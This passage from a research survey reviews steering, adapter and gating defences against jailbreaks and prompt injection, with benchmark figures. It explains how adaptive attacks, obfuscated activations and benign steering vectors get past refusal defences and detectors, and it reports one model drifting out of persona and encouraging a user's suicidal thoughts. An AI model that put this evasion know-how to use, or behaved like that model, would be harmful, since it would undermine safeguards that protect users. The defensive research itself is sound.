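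Each direction was tested on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group wrong. With strong steering along the main safety direction, Gemma 2 9B refused every prompt in both groups. Llama 3 8B refused 99% of the first group and 100% of the second, and Qwen 7B refused 94% and 97%. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering. The choice of direction mostly affected how the refusals were worded. For example, directions from vague questions produced short expressions of confusion.

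These figures are close to the worst case for steering. The strengths were high enough to make most models refuse almost everything, and the models already refused half of the harmless prompts without steering. Weaker steering has smaller side effects. At the strength of 0.3 that Lowet and Kurzeja chose for Qwen3.5 4B, the refusal direction raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Scores on general knowledge and school maths hardly changed.

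Steering may have to be much stronger to overcome an attack that is already working. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to restore refusals in Qwen2.5 1.5B after an attacker had prefilled the start of the answer, by adding a similar direction at every position in the answer. The best settings restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. At higher strengths, its text broke down. A detector that only read the same internal signal caught every attacked harmful request and flagged no harmless ones. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, but adding a fixed vector did not use it. A gate can use that information, but it also gives attackers a new component to target.

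### Steering through sparse autoencoder features

A difference of averages can mix refusal with whatever else distinguishes the two sets of requests, such as topic or style. Some researchers therefore steer with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that breaks activations down into features. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at which features were active while the model refused one plainly harmful request, found fewer than 100 candidates, and tested them on 250 other prompts. They then held the most effective feature at a constant value $c$. If $z$ is the feature's normal value and $d$ its direction in the activations, this amounts to

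$$h' = h + (c - z)\,d$$

Most features are inactive on most tokens, so $z$ is usually zero and the software adds nearly the same vector, $c\,d$, at every token. The method therefore shares the main weakness of a fixed vector, although it finds a different direction.

The table gives results for two values of $c$. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks. Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that gradually leads up to the harmful request.

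| Measure | No steering | $c = 10$ | $c = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo attack success rate | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

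Steering did protect the model, including in conversations, although the Crescendo tests covered only five topics. But it also made the model much less capable. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the knowledge and maths tests, so the scores fell because the model's answers got worse. On multiple-choice questions, it picked option C far more often than the others. Amplifying an unrelated feature that made the model talk about philosophy could damage its ability even more. The losses therefore seem to come from forcing a feature to stay active, whatever it represents. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with milder steering. Its refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, but its refusals of safe ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and its maths score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

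More recent work suggests that strengthening refusal is not enough when a harmful request looks like a legitimate task. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 harmful requests disguised by a plausible role, purpose or format. A version of Qwen3.5 4B without chat training gave harmful answers to 90.3% of them. When Ding and colleagues adapted O'Brien and colleagues' method to this model, 65.0% of the answers were still harmful and only 2.3% were clear refusals. Another 19.0% were broken text, which would have counted as successes for the defence if only harmful answers had been measured.

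Their own method, REINS, lets the model begin its answer without steering, then uses gradients to find the features that most support that opening. It restarts the answer with those features set to zero, and strengthens a fixed set of refusal features over the first part of the new answer. Harmful answers fell to 26.3%, clear refusals rose to 63.7%, and only 2.7% of outputs were broken. Both parts contributed, since suppressing the harmful features alone often led to safe answers that were not refusals, while strengthening refusal alone left many harmful answers.

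REINS still lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, from 50.0% to 45.4%, and increased over-refusal. The prompts were also static. Ding and colleagues had revised them against the unsteered model, so prompts revised against REINS might succeed more often.

### Keeping the model in its usual persona

In many jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play a character who would help, and strengthening refusal may not undo the character. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on language models that are not transformers. Role-play attacks still succeeded 38.0% of the time when steering only amplified refusal, 79.5% when it only suppressed a separate persona direction, and 17.5% when it did both. These results may not carry over to transformers, because the persona direction was similar to the refusal direction in both transformers tested (cosines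 of 0.58 to 0.82), but mostly pointed away from refusal in the non-transformers.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem in transformers by steering towards the model's normal character. Each model answered questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction found by subtracting the average role-playing activation from the average normal one.

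One test of steering with the Assistant direction used 1,100 static jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, while the same harmful questions without a persona succeeded only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Adding the Assistant direction made harmful answers much rarer. The steered models usually gave harmless advice on the same subject rather than refusing.

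Because a constant push also affects conversations that need no correction, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. It sets a minimum $\tau$ for how far an activation may fall along the axis $v$, here a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)\,v$$

If the activation is at or above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$, so the correction grows with the model's distance from its usual character. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded across role-playing and normal answers. This was close to the average for normal answers, so the cap probably nudges some ordinary answers too.

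Capping worked only when Lu and colleagues applied it at several layers together. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. That is a much better trade-off between safety and performance than O'Brien and colleagues got by holding a feature at a constant value. But a 60% reduction from the starting rates above would leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, which may make the final figures look better than they should. The four ability tests do not measure over-refusal.

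The cap may help users who are not attacking the model. In long simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis without any jailbreak. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide, and capping mitigated this.

### Reasoning models

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of a model's written reasoning on refusal from the effect of its activations. They took a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and gave it 100 harmful requests that it always refused. They subtracted the refusal direction and measured how often the model complied. The table shows how the compliance rate depended on the reasoning.

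| Reasoning given to the model | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning, unchanged | Yes | 39–43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning written under steering | No | 48% |

Steering overcame refusal in fewer than half of the cases when the original reasoning stayed in place, because that reasoning still favoured refusal, and it worked better when the reasoning was removed. Reasoning written under steering was enough to make the model comply with almost half of the requests even after the steering had stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depended on both the activations and the written reasoning, and steering along a single direction controlled it fully only when it could affect both.

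Yang and colleagues tested subtracting the direction but not adding it, as a defender would. If the effect is symmetrical, steering only the final answer would work poorly once a jailbreak had produced compliant reasoning, so the defender would need to steer the reasoning too. This dependence on reasoning may not be inevitable, since models trained with ACT usually kept refusing even when researchers replaced their reasoning with compliant text. Yang and colleagues' evidence also comes from one small model.

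Results from ordinary chat models also complicate the single-direction account. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal together, their three models stopped refusing 70% to 87% of the harmful prompts in a shared test. Removing a direction computed from a single kind usually stopped fewer than a quarter of those refusals. Many different directions can make a model refuse, but removing one of them often leaves others working.

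### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can make the models easier to attack. In the worked example, suppose a developer adds $v = (1, -2)$ at strength 2 to improve formatting. This vector's score along the refusal direction is $-1$, so every request's score falls by 2. The score of the harmful training request at $(4, 3)$ drops from 4.8 to 2.8, which is below the threshold, so the model answers it.

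Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured this effect in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They computed one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals, using 100 harmless instructions with refusing and compliant openings. They computed another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format, by comparing 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of Llama 2's answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

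On 400 plainly worded requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is more surprising because that vector came from formatting data alone, while the compliance vector is designed to suppress refusal.

Both vectors also helped adaptive attackers who could only send messages. One automated attack, which rewrites a request in response to the model's answers, succeeded 77% of the time against Llama 2 without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two weaker attacks gained 4 to 14 percentage points, in tests on only 50 requests.

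Xiong and colleagues offer two linked explanations. First, steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the very start of the answer, where safety training has its strongest effect. As with prefilling, an answer that begins with an agreeable phrase or an opening bracket tends to continue in the same way. Second, steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 60% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with either vector, though the exact share means little because such maps distort distances.

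In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric explanation more directly. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters using vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and a tendency to flatter. Depending on the vector, the success rate of simple static jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The trait's name poorly predicted the effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

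The steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. The cosine between the two vectors explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success rate of one attack in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Among the Qwen models where the relationship held, it was steeper in the larger ones.

Li and colleagues then removed the overlapping part of each vector:

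$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. In the worked example this turns $(1, -2)$ into $(1.6, -1.2)$, which has a score of zero and so leaves refusals alone. In the real models it consistently reduced the effect on jailbreaks, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that the overlap causes the harm. Xiong and colleagues had some success with a different remedy, which was to include harmful requests in the data used to compute the compliance vector. Removing one direction is easy to do before deployment, but it may miss part of the problem in models where several directions contribute to refusal.

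## Adapters and steering that switch on for suspect inputs

Adding the refusal direction to every input pushes harmless requests towards refusal along with harmful ones. A gate avoids this by leaving the model alone unless a request looks harmful. If $g(x)$ is the gate's output for the request $x$, gated steering becomes

$$h' = h + g(x)\,\alpha v$$

An on-off gate outputs only 0 or 1, so it applies either the full intervention or none. A continuous gate can also output values in between, so a doubtful request gets weaker steering. Gates also work with adapters and soft prompts. DDPO's network does something similar without a separate gate by computing a new vector for each request.

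A gate needs more information than the refusal direction provides. In the previous section's worked example, the harmless question with alarming words scored higher along that direction than the jailbreak. Gates therefore use other directions in the activations or a trained classifier.

### Switching the refusal direction on and off

Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses a second vector, the condition vector $c$, as an on-off gate. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, computed it from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and an equal number of everyday instructions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction that best captured the variation between the two sets. Leaving aside a small technical adjustment, the gate is

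$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\cos(h, c)| > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At some layers harmful requests have the smaller cosine, so the inequality is reversed. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and the direction of the inequality that best separate the training prompts. Once the gate opens, the software adds the refusal direction at every later step.

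On new prompts, refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for Qwen 1.5 and from 19.3% to 83.3% for Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 2.2% and from 1.0% to 2.4%, respectively. But the harmless prompts were again everyday instructions, so the gate only had to separate two very different kinds of text.

CAST's threshold separates harmful requests from everyday instructions, but it can fail badly on harmless text that resembles neither. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three models, and all three scored zero on two sets of maths problems. Without CAST, they solved 79% to 96% of the easier set. In Llama 3.1 8B, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them.

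Better tuning may prevent this. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tuned CAST on separate validation data, and the same Llama model then lost only 0.07 points on MMLU.

### Mixing in the output of a side network

Researchers at Apple apply the intervention to the model's output. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) run a small side network next to the frozen model. It reads the model's activations at every layer and computes its own logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities for the next token. The final probabilities come from a mixture of the two sets of logits:

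$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda(x)\,z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda(x))\,z_{\text{side}}\big]$$

The output is the original model's when $\lambda$ is 1 and depends only on the side network's logits when $\lambda$ is 0. A second side network classifies the request and sets $\lambda$. In the experiments, it set $\lambda$ to 1 for requests it classified as safe and to 0 for all others. Neither side network alters the original model's activations, so a developer can update one without retraining the other.

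Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr 7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training. They trained the side network with DPO on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LoRA on the same data. They also tried a version that copies the model's last two layers and trains only the copies. JailbreakBench, in the table, is another collection of harmful requests.

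| Version of Zephyr 7B | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 | 51.2% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 | 46.0% |
| Gated side network | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 | 48.7% |
| Gated copied layers | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 | 50.2% |

Krishna and colleagues calculated that the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score with the gated side network and 90% with LoRA, so the side network's safety tax was 8 percentage points lower. On MMLU, it was 5 points lower.

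The side network depended heavily on the gate. Without one, its best setting reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score, and giving it more influence quickly made the answers worse. With the gate, it could take over completely on suspect requests with little effect on the MT-Bench score.

Some of the drop in the StrongREJECT score to 0.04 may therefore reflect poor writing, since the benchmark also gives low scores to unhelpful answers. Krishna and colleagues noticed this effect in an earlier version of the side network. The copied layers, which produced better answers without a gate, reduced the score only to 0.11.

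The classifier was good but not perfect. Classifiers of the same design, built on four other models, scored a random unsafe prompt as riskier than a random safe one 93% to 94% of the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the classifier's accuracy and suggest that a continuous gate would be more robust.

### Scaling a safety LoRA

*CLEAR* (2026) uses a continuous gate to control a LoRA:

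$$h' = \big(W + g(x)\,\Delta W\big)h$$

Here $h$ is the activation entering a weight matrix $W$, and $\Delta W$ is the LoRA's update to that matrix. The model first reads the request with the LoRA off, and a small network computes the gate value $g(x)$ from the activations at three layers. This value then stays fixed for the whole answer.

The training data was about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The LoRA learned only from harmful requests with safe answers, while the gate learned from harmful and harmless requests. Besides an ordinary classification loss, the gate has a loss for each pair of a harmful request $u$ and a harmless one $s$:

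$$\max\big(0,\; m - (g(u) - g(s))\big)$$

This term is zero once the harmful request scores at least $m$ higher than the harmless one, and the pairs the gate gets most wrong count most. With the classification loss alone, Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers 3.25% of the time instead of never, and refused 14.4% of the safe XSTest prompts instead of 9.6%.

The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and an always-on LoRA, all trained on the same data. The maths test is GSM8K.

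| Training | Llama 3 8B: harmful answers | Llama 3 8B: safe prompts refused | Llama 3 8B: maths | Gemma 2 2B: harmful answers | Gemma 2 2B: safe prompts refused | Gemma 2 2B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 38.1% |
| LoRA, always on | 0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
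| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

On Llama, the gate preserved most of the maths ability that the always-on LoRA lost, but harmful answers got through slightly more often. On Gemma, it preserved less of that ability, and the model refused more than twice as many safe prompts as it did with the always-on LoRA.

The fall from 32.25% to 0.5% comes from a test of whether the model refuses HarmBench's own requests, not whether it resists jailbreaks. The model generated one answer for each harmful behaviour in the benchmark, always choosing the most probable next token, and *CLEAR* names no attack method for the test. The starting rate is well above the 12.4% that Zou and colleagues found for plain requests to the same model, perhaps because the two tests used different parts of HarmBench.

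Results from smaller models suggest that CLEAR's gate doesn't switch on only for harmful prompts. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, it gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one only 78% of the time, and the average difference was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet harmful answers fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. With so much overlap between the scores, the LoRA was probably acting on most requests, including harmless ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gate ranked 96% of pairs correctly, and the average difference rose to 0.24.

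CLEAR scores only the request, so it cannot respond if the answer later becomes harmful. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that accept both images and text, checks an on-off gate throughout the answer, which gives it more than one chance to detect an attack. When the gate detects a risk, the LoRA switches on for the next token and stays on for a short period.

A gate can control soft prompts too. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier that skips the soft prompts when a request seems safe enough. Otherwise the model receives a general safety prompt and a weighted mixture of prompts for four kinds of harm. In a preliminary test on Mistral 7B, the general prompt alone raised the share of safe answers from 54.0% to 91.5%, while the mixture alone raised it to 71.0%. But the safe answers were more helpful with the mixture, scoring 7.4 compared with 5.3, so HiRoute uses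 both.

### Steering that almost vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer has no separate gate. Sheng and colleagues use a matrix $\Delta$ to compute the steering vector from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h$$

$\Delta h$ should be close to zero on harmless requests and close to the refusal direction $r$ on harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the null space, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so $Ph = 0$ for every harmless activation in the collection. They then set $\Delta = MP$ and choose $M$ so that $MPh$ is as close as possible to $r$ on 2,000 harmful prompts.

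The previous section's worked example had two harmless training requests, at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both lie on one line, so the null space is the direction $(1,1)$, at right angles to it. The harmful training requests, at $(2,5)$ and $(4,3)$, have equal components in that direction because the entries of each add up to 7. The solution is therefore

$$\Delta h = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{7}\,r, \qquad r = (3,4)$$

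which adds exactly $r$ to both harmful requests at strength 1. The table shows what happens to the other three requests at strength 2. The model still refuses above a score of 3.

| Request | Activation | Score without steering | Score with AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 (answered) | 3.1 (refused) |
| Harmless question with alarming words | (2, 1) | 2.0 (answered) | 6.3 (refused) |
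| Ordinary harmless question | (1, −1) | −0.2 (answered) | −0.2 (answered) |

Steering leaves the ordinary question unaffected at any strength, which no fixed vector could guarantee. It can still affect the question with alarming words, because that question differs from the harmless training requests. Adding it to the training data would not help in this small example, since the harmless requests would then span both dimensions and leave no null space.

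In real models, harmless activations usually vary at least a little in most of the thousands of dimensions. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the roughly 60% of directions with the least variation as if they had none, so the steering on harmless requests is small but not exactly zero.

AlphaSteer was tested on seven kinds of static jailbreak, none of which appeared in its training data. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

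| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts answered | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | Qwen2.5 7B: safe prompts answered | Gemma 2 9B: attacks | Gemma 2 9B: safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 97.2% | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| Fixed refusal direction | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 71.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| CAST | 19.4% | 90.0% | 32.7% | 93.6% | 27.0% | 76.4% |
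| AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 91.2% | 2.7% | 95.6% | 1.8% | 79.2% |

AlphaSteer gave much of the fixed direction's protection with little over-refusal, and GSM8K scores stayed within 3 points of the originals. The weakest result was on Llama, where attacks that encode the request still succeeded 37% of the time.

AlphaSteer's protection could also depend sharply on the steering strength. Against two versions of an attack that scrambles the text of a request, it blocked 2% and 0% of attempts at a strength of 0.4, but 99% and 84% at the default of 0.5. A developer who tuned the strength on easier attacks could easily have set it too low.

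*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) again uses an explicit gate, which takes a separate continuous value for each token. It reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models, especially Qwen2.5 7B.

### Rewordings and harmless near-neighbours

Canesse and colleagues tested these methods on harmful and harmless prompts that are harder to tell apart. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 variants of each (including paraphrases, translations and misspellings) and 10 harmless prompts with the same format or alarming words.

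Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts answered. AdaSteer also varies the steering strength according to how harmful the request seems.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 98.6% | 32.2% / 99.2% | 31.2% / 97.1% | 18.2% / 98.8% |
| Ungated steering | 95.6% / 66.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |
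| CAST | 82.5% / 82.4% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 58.5% / 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 84.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.6% / 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 94.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% |

All three selective methods interfered with far fewer harmless prompts than ungated steering did. But with AlphaSteer, models still did not refuse 7.5% to 34.2% of the harmful requests, even though nobody had designed the variants to defeat it. AlphaSteer also made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Most of these resembled harmful requests in format rather than vocabulary, so the steering seems to respond partly to a prompt's format.

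AlphaSteer also lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points, and on every model the drop was larger than CAST's. Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found CAST far more damaging because it failed on maths. The harm a selective method does to ordinary use seems to depend on its tuning and on which harmless prompts the developer used to fit it.

### When the gate misses an attack

An on-off gate that misses an attack leaves the user talking to the original model. Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the gate misses, $a_{\text{on}}$ the attack success rate with the intervention on, and $a_{\text{off}}$ the rate with it off. The overall rate is

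$$\mathrm{ASR} = (1-m)\,a_{\text{on}} + m\,a_{\text{off}}$$

Suppose that attacks succeed 32% of the time against the original model and 0.5% of the time with an adapter on, and that the gate misses 10% of them. The overall rate is then

$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 3.65\%$$

Most of this rate comes from attacks the gate misses, so even a perfect adapter would lower it only to 3.2%. An attacker who learns which inputs the gate misses can send only those and succeed 32% of the time. If the adapter were always on, the rate would stay at 0.5% for the same set of attacks.

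The calculation also assumes that missed attacks succeed no more often than others. But a gate that reads the model's own activations may miss the same disguised requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful. If the missed attacks succeeded 80% of the time, the overall success rate would be 8.45%.

Few experiments have tried to exploit this weakness. Lee et al. and Krishna et al. evaluated their gates on prompts prepared in advance. *CLEAR* acknowledges that harmful requests with low gate scores can bypass its adapter, and includes an exploratory attack that directly alters Gemma 2 2B's activations. The attack succeeded against CLEAR's adapter 0% to 18.4% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 31% to 54% against an always-on LoRA.

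That test provides little evidence about the gate alone, because the defended model also had a component that pulled suspicious activations towards those of harmless prompts. The attack also searched for changes that would make the model begin a harmful answer, with no separate objective of lowering the gate's score.

Sheng and colleagues gave an attacker full access to AlphaSteer and ran a gradient search for token strings with the steering in place. The attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% against a fixed refusal direction and 42.5% against undefended Llama 3.1 8B. This is better evidence than a static test, but the search ran for only 200 steps, so Nasr and colleagues' objection to general-purpose attacks with small budgets applies here too.

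*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar constraint to models that accept images. Its adaptive attacker knows the steering vectors and their strengths. However, the defender computes those vectors from attack images altered by the same amount as the test images, an advantage the defence might not have in practice.

Attackers can fool the kinds of detectors that gates rely on. The attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) produced harmful behaviour while keeping the model's activations inconspicuous to several types of detector, including classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests. A gate built on such a classifier would fail to switch on its safety adapter during an attack like this.

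## Whether the defences survive adaptive and multi-turn attacks

A defence that stops an attack 99% of the time gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If the tries are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a program can send 100 messages in minutes.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get past a defence than others. In the extreme case, one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but repeating every request 100 times gains the attacker nothing. When attackers resend the same prompts, differences in difficulty between requests can only push the true rate after 100 tries below 63%.

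Attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the first try has a 1% chance of success and each failure helps the attacker raise the chance by one percentage point. The probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is then

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{100}\right)$$

If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success is 43% after 10 tries and 90% after 20. If the chance stays at 1%, those figures are 10% and 18%. A static test measures only the starting rate, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

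### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues studied attackers who learn in this way. Their attacks on 12 published defences all repeat the same loop: propose some candidates, score how the system responds, keep the most promising, and use them to write the next batch. They used four versions of it:

- A gradient attack computes which tokens to change, which requires access to the weights.
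- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model as the attacker. It gets five tries per session and sees the system's answer and a score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and updated the attacker's weights according to what worked.
- A search attack has a language model rewrite the best earlier candidates, eight at a time, while another model grades the results. It stops after 800 tries.
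- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also checked apparent successes by hand, since the trained attacker sometimes raised its score without really succeeding.

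In four of the 12 defences, the developer trains a prompt or the protected model. Two of these, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other two, from *StruQ* (2024) and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), are meant to stop prompt injection. In both of these, the developer puts untrusted text in a separately marked part of the input and trains the model to ignore any instructions there.

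| Defence | What the developer trains | Test | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | A text suffix | Harmful requests from HarmBench | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit breakers | A LoRA | Harmful requests from HarmBench | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | All the weights | Injections that demand a fixed phrase | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
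| Meta-SecAlign | A LoRA | Injections against an agent that uses tools | 96% (search) |

The increase was especially large for Meta-SecAlign, against which adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Its developers had reported a success rate of about 2% for static injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as messaging and travel booking. Nasr and colleagues used only 80 of the AgentDojo cases, but the static attack succeeded in just 5% of those, so the choice of cases explains little of the increase. With RPO, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

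The table doesn't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable, because they mostly followed each defence's original test. Those tests involve different tasks, such as getting a model to print a fixed phrase or to explain how to commit a crime.

Human attackers tested only the defences that the researchers ran on AgentDojo, so RPO, circuit breakers and StruQ faced only automated attacks. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

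The competition also shows that the success rate per attempt can be misleading. Only 0.4% of submissions worked against one combination of model and defence, yet the competitors as a group beat every challenge. The automated search, by contrast, usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 tries, which suggests that the remaining cases were much harder for it.

### Small updates or weak training attacks

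Adaptive attacks can also defeat defences that are not lightweight. StruQ used full fine-tuning on two models with 7 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning attack still succeeded in every case. In StruQ's own earlier tests, handwritten injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, but a gradient attack succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

The two Meta-SecAlign models used LoRA, with a rank of 64 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In their developers' tests, static attacks rarely worked, but a gradient attack succeeded 20.7% of the time against the smaller model and 47.1% against the larger one.

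StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both built their training data by inserting an ordinary instruction into the untrusted text, sometimes with a fake reply before it, without searching for wording that would fool the model. Nasr and colleagues blame this kind of training, citing work on image classifiers where training on a fixed set of weak attacks gave little protection and only attacks optimised during training produced real robustness.

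The size of the update may still matter. In the DefensiveTokens experiments, which used the same data and loss for every method, full fine-tuning resisted optimised injections somewhat better than LoRA. However, the difference was small compared with the gap in resistance between static and adaptive attacks.

In a more direct test, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same rank-64 LoRA as Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B but trained it on much stronger injections. For each training example, an attacker model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds and tried them on the current version of the defended model. Training then used the most effective of these 240 injections.

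They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, which rewards the model for preferring a safe answer $y^+$ to an unsafe one $y^-$ more strongly than the original model does. But the original model is easily fooled by injections, so DPO ties training to a poor standard. SecPO compares the new model's response to the injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$ with the original model's response to the same input without the injection, $x_{\text{clean}}$:

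$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^+\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^-\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Without the injection, the original model is unlikely to give the unsafe answer, so the new model has to make that answer much less likely before the loss becomes small. The change matters most for examples where the injection strongly affects the original model.

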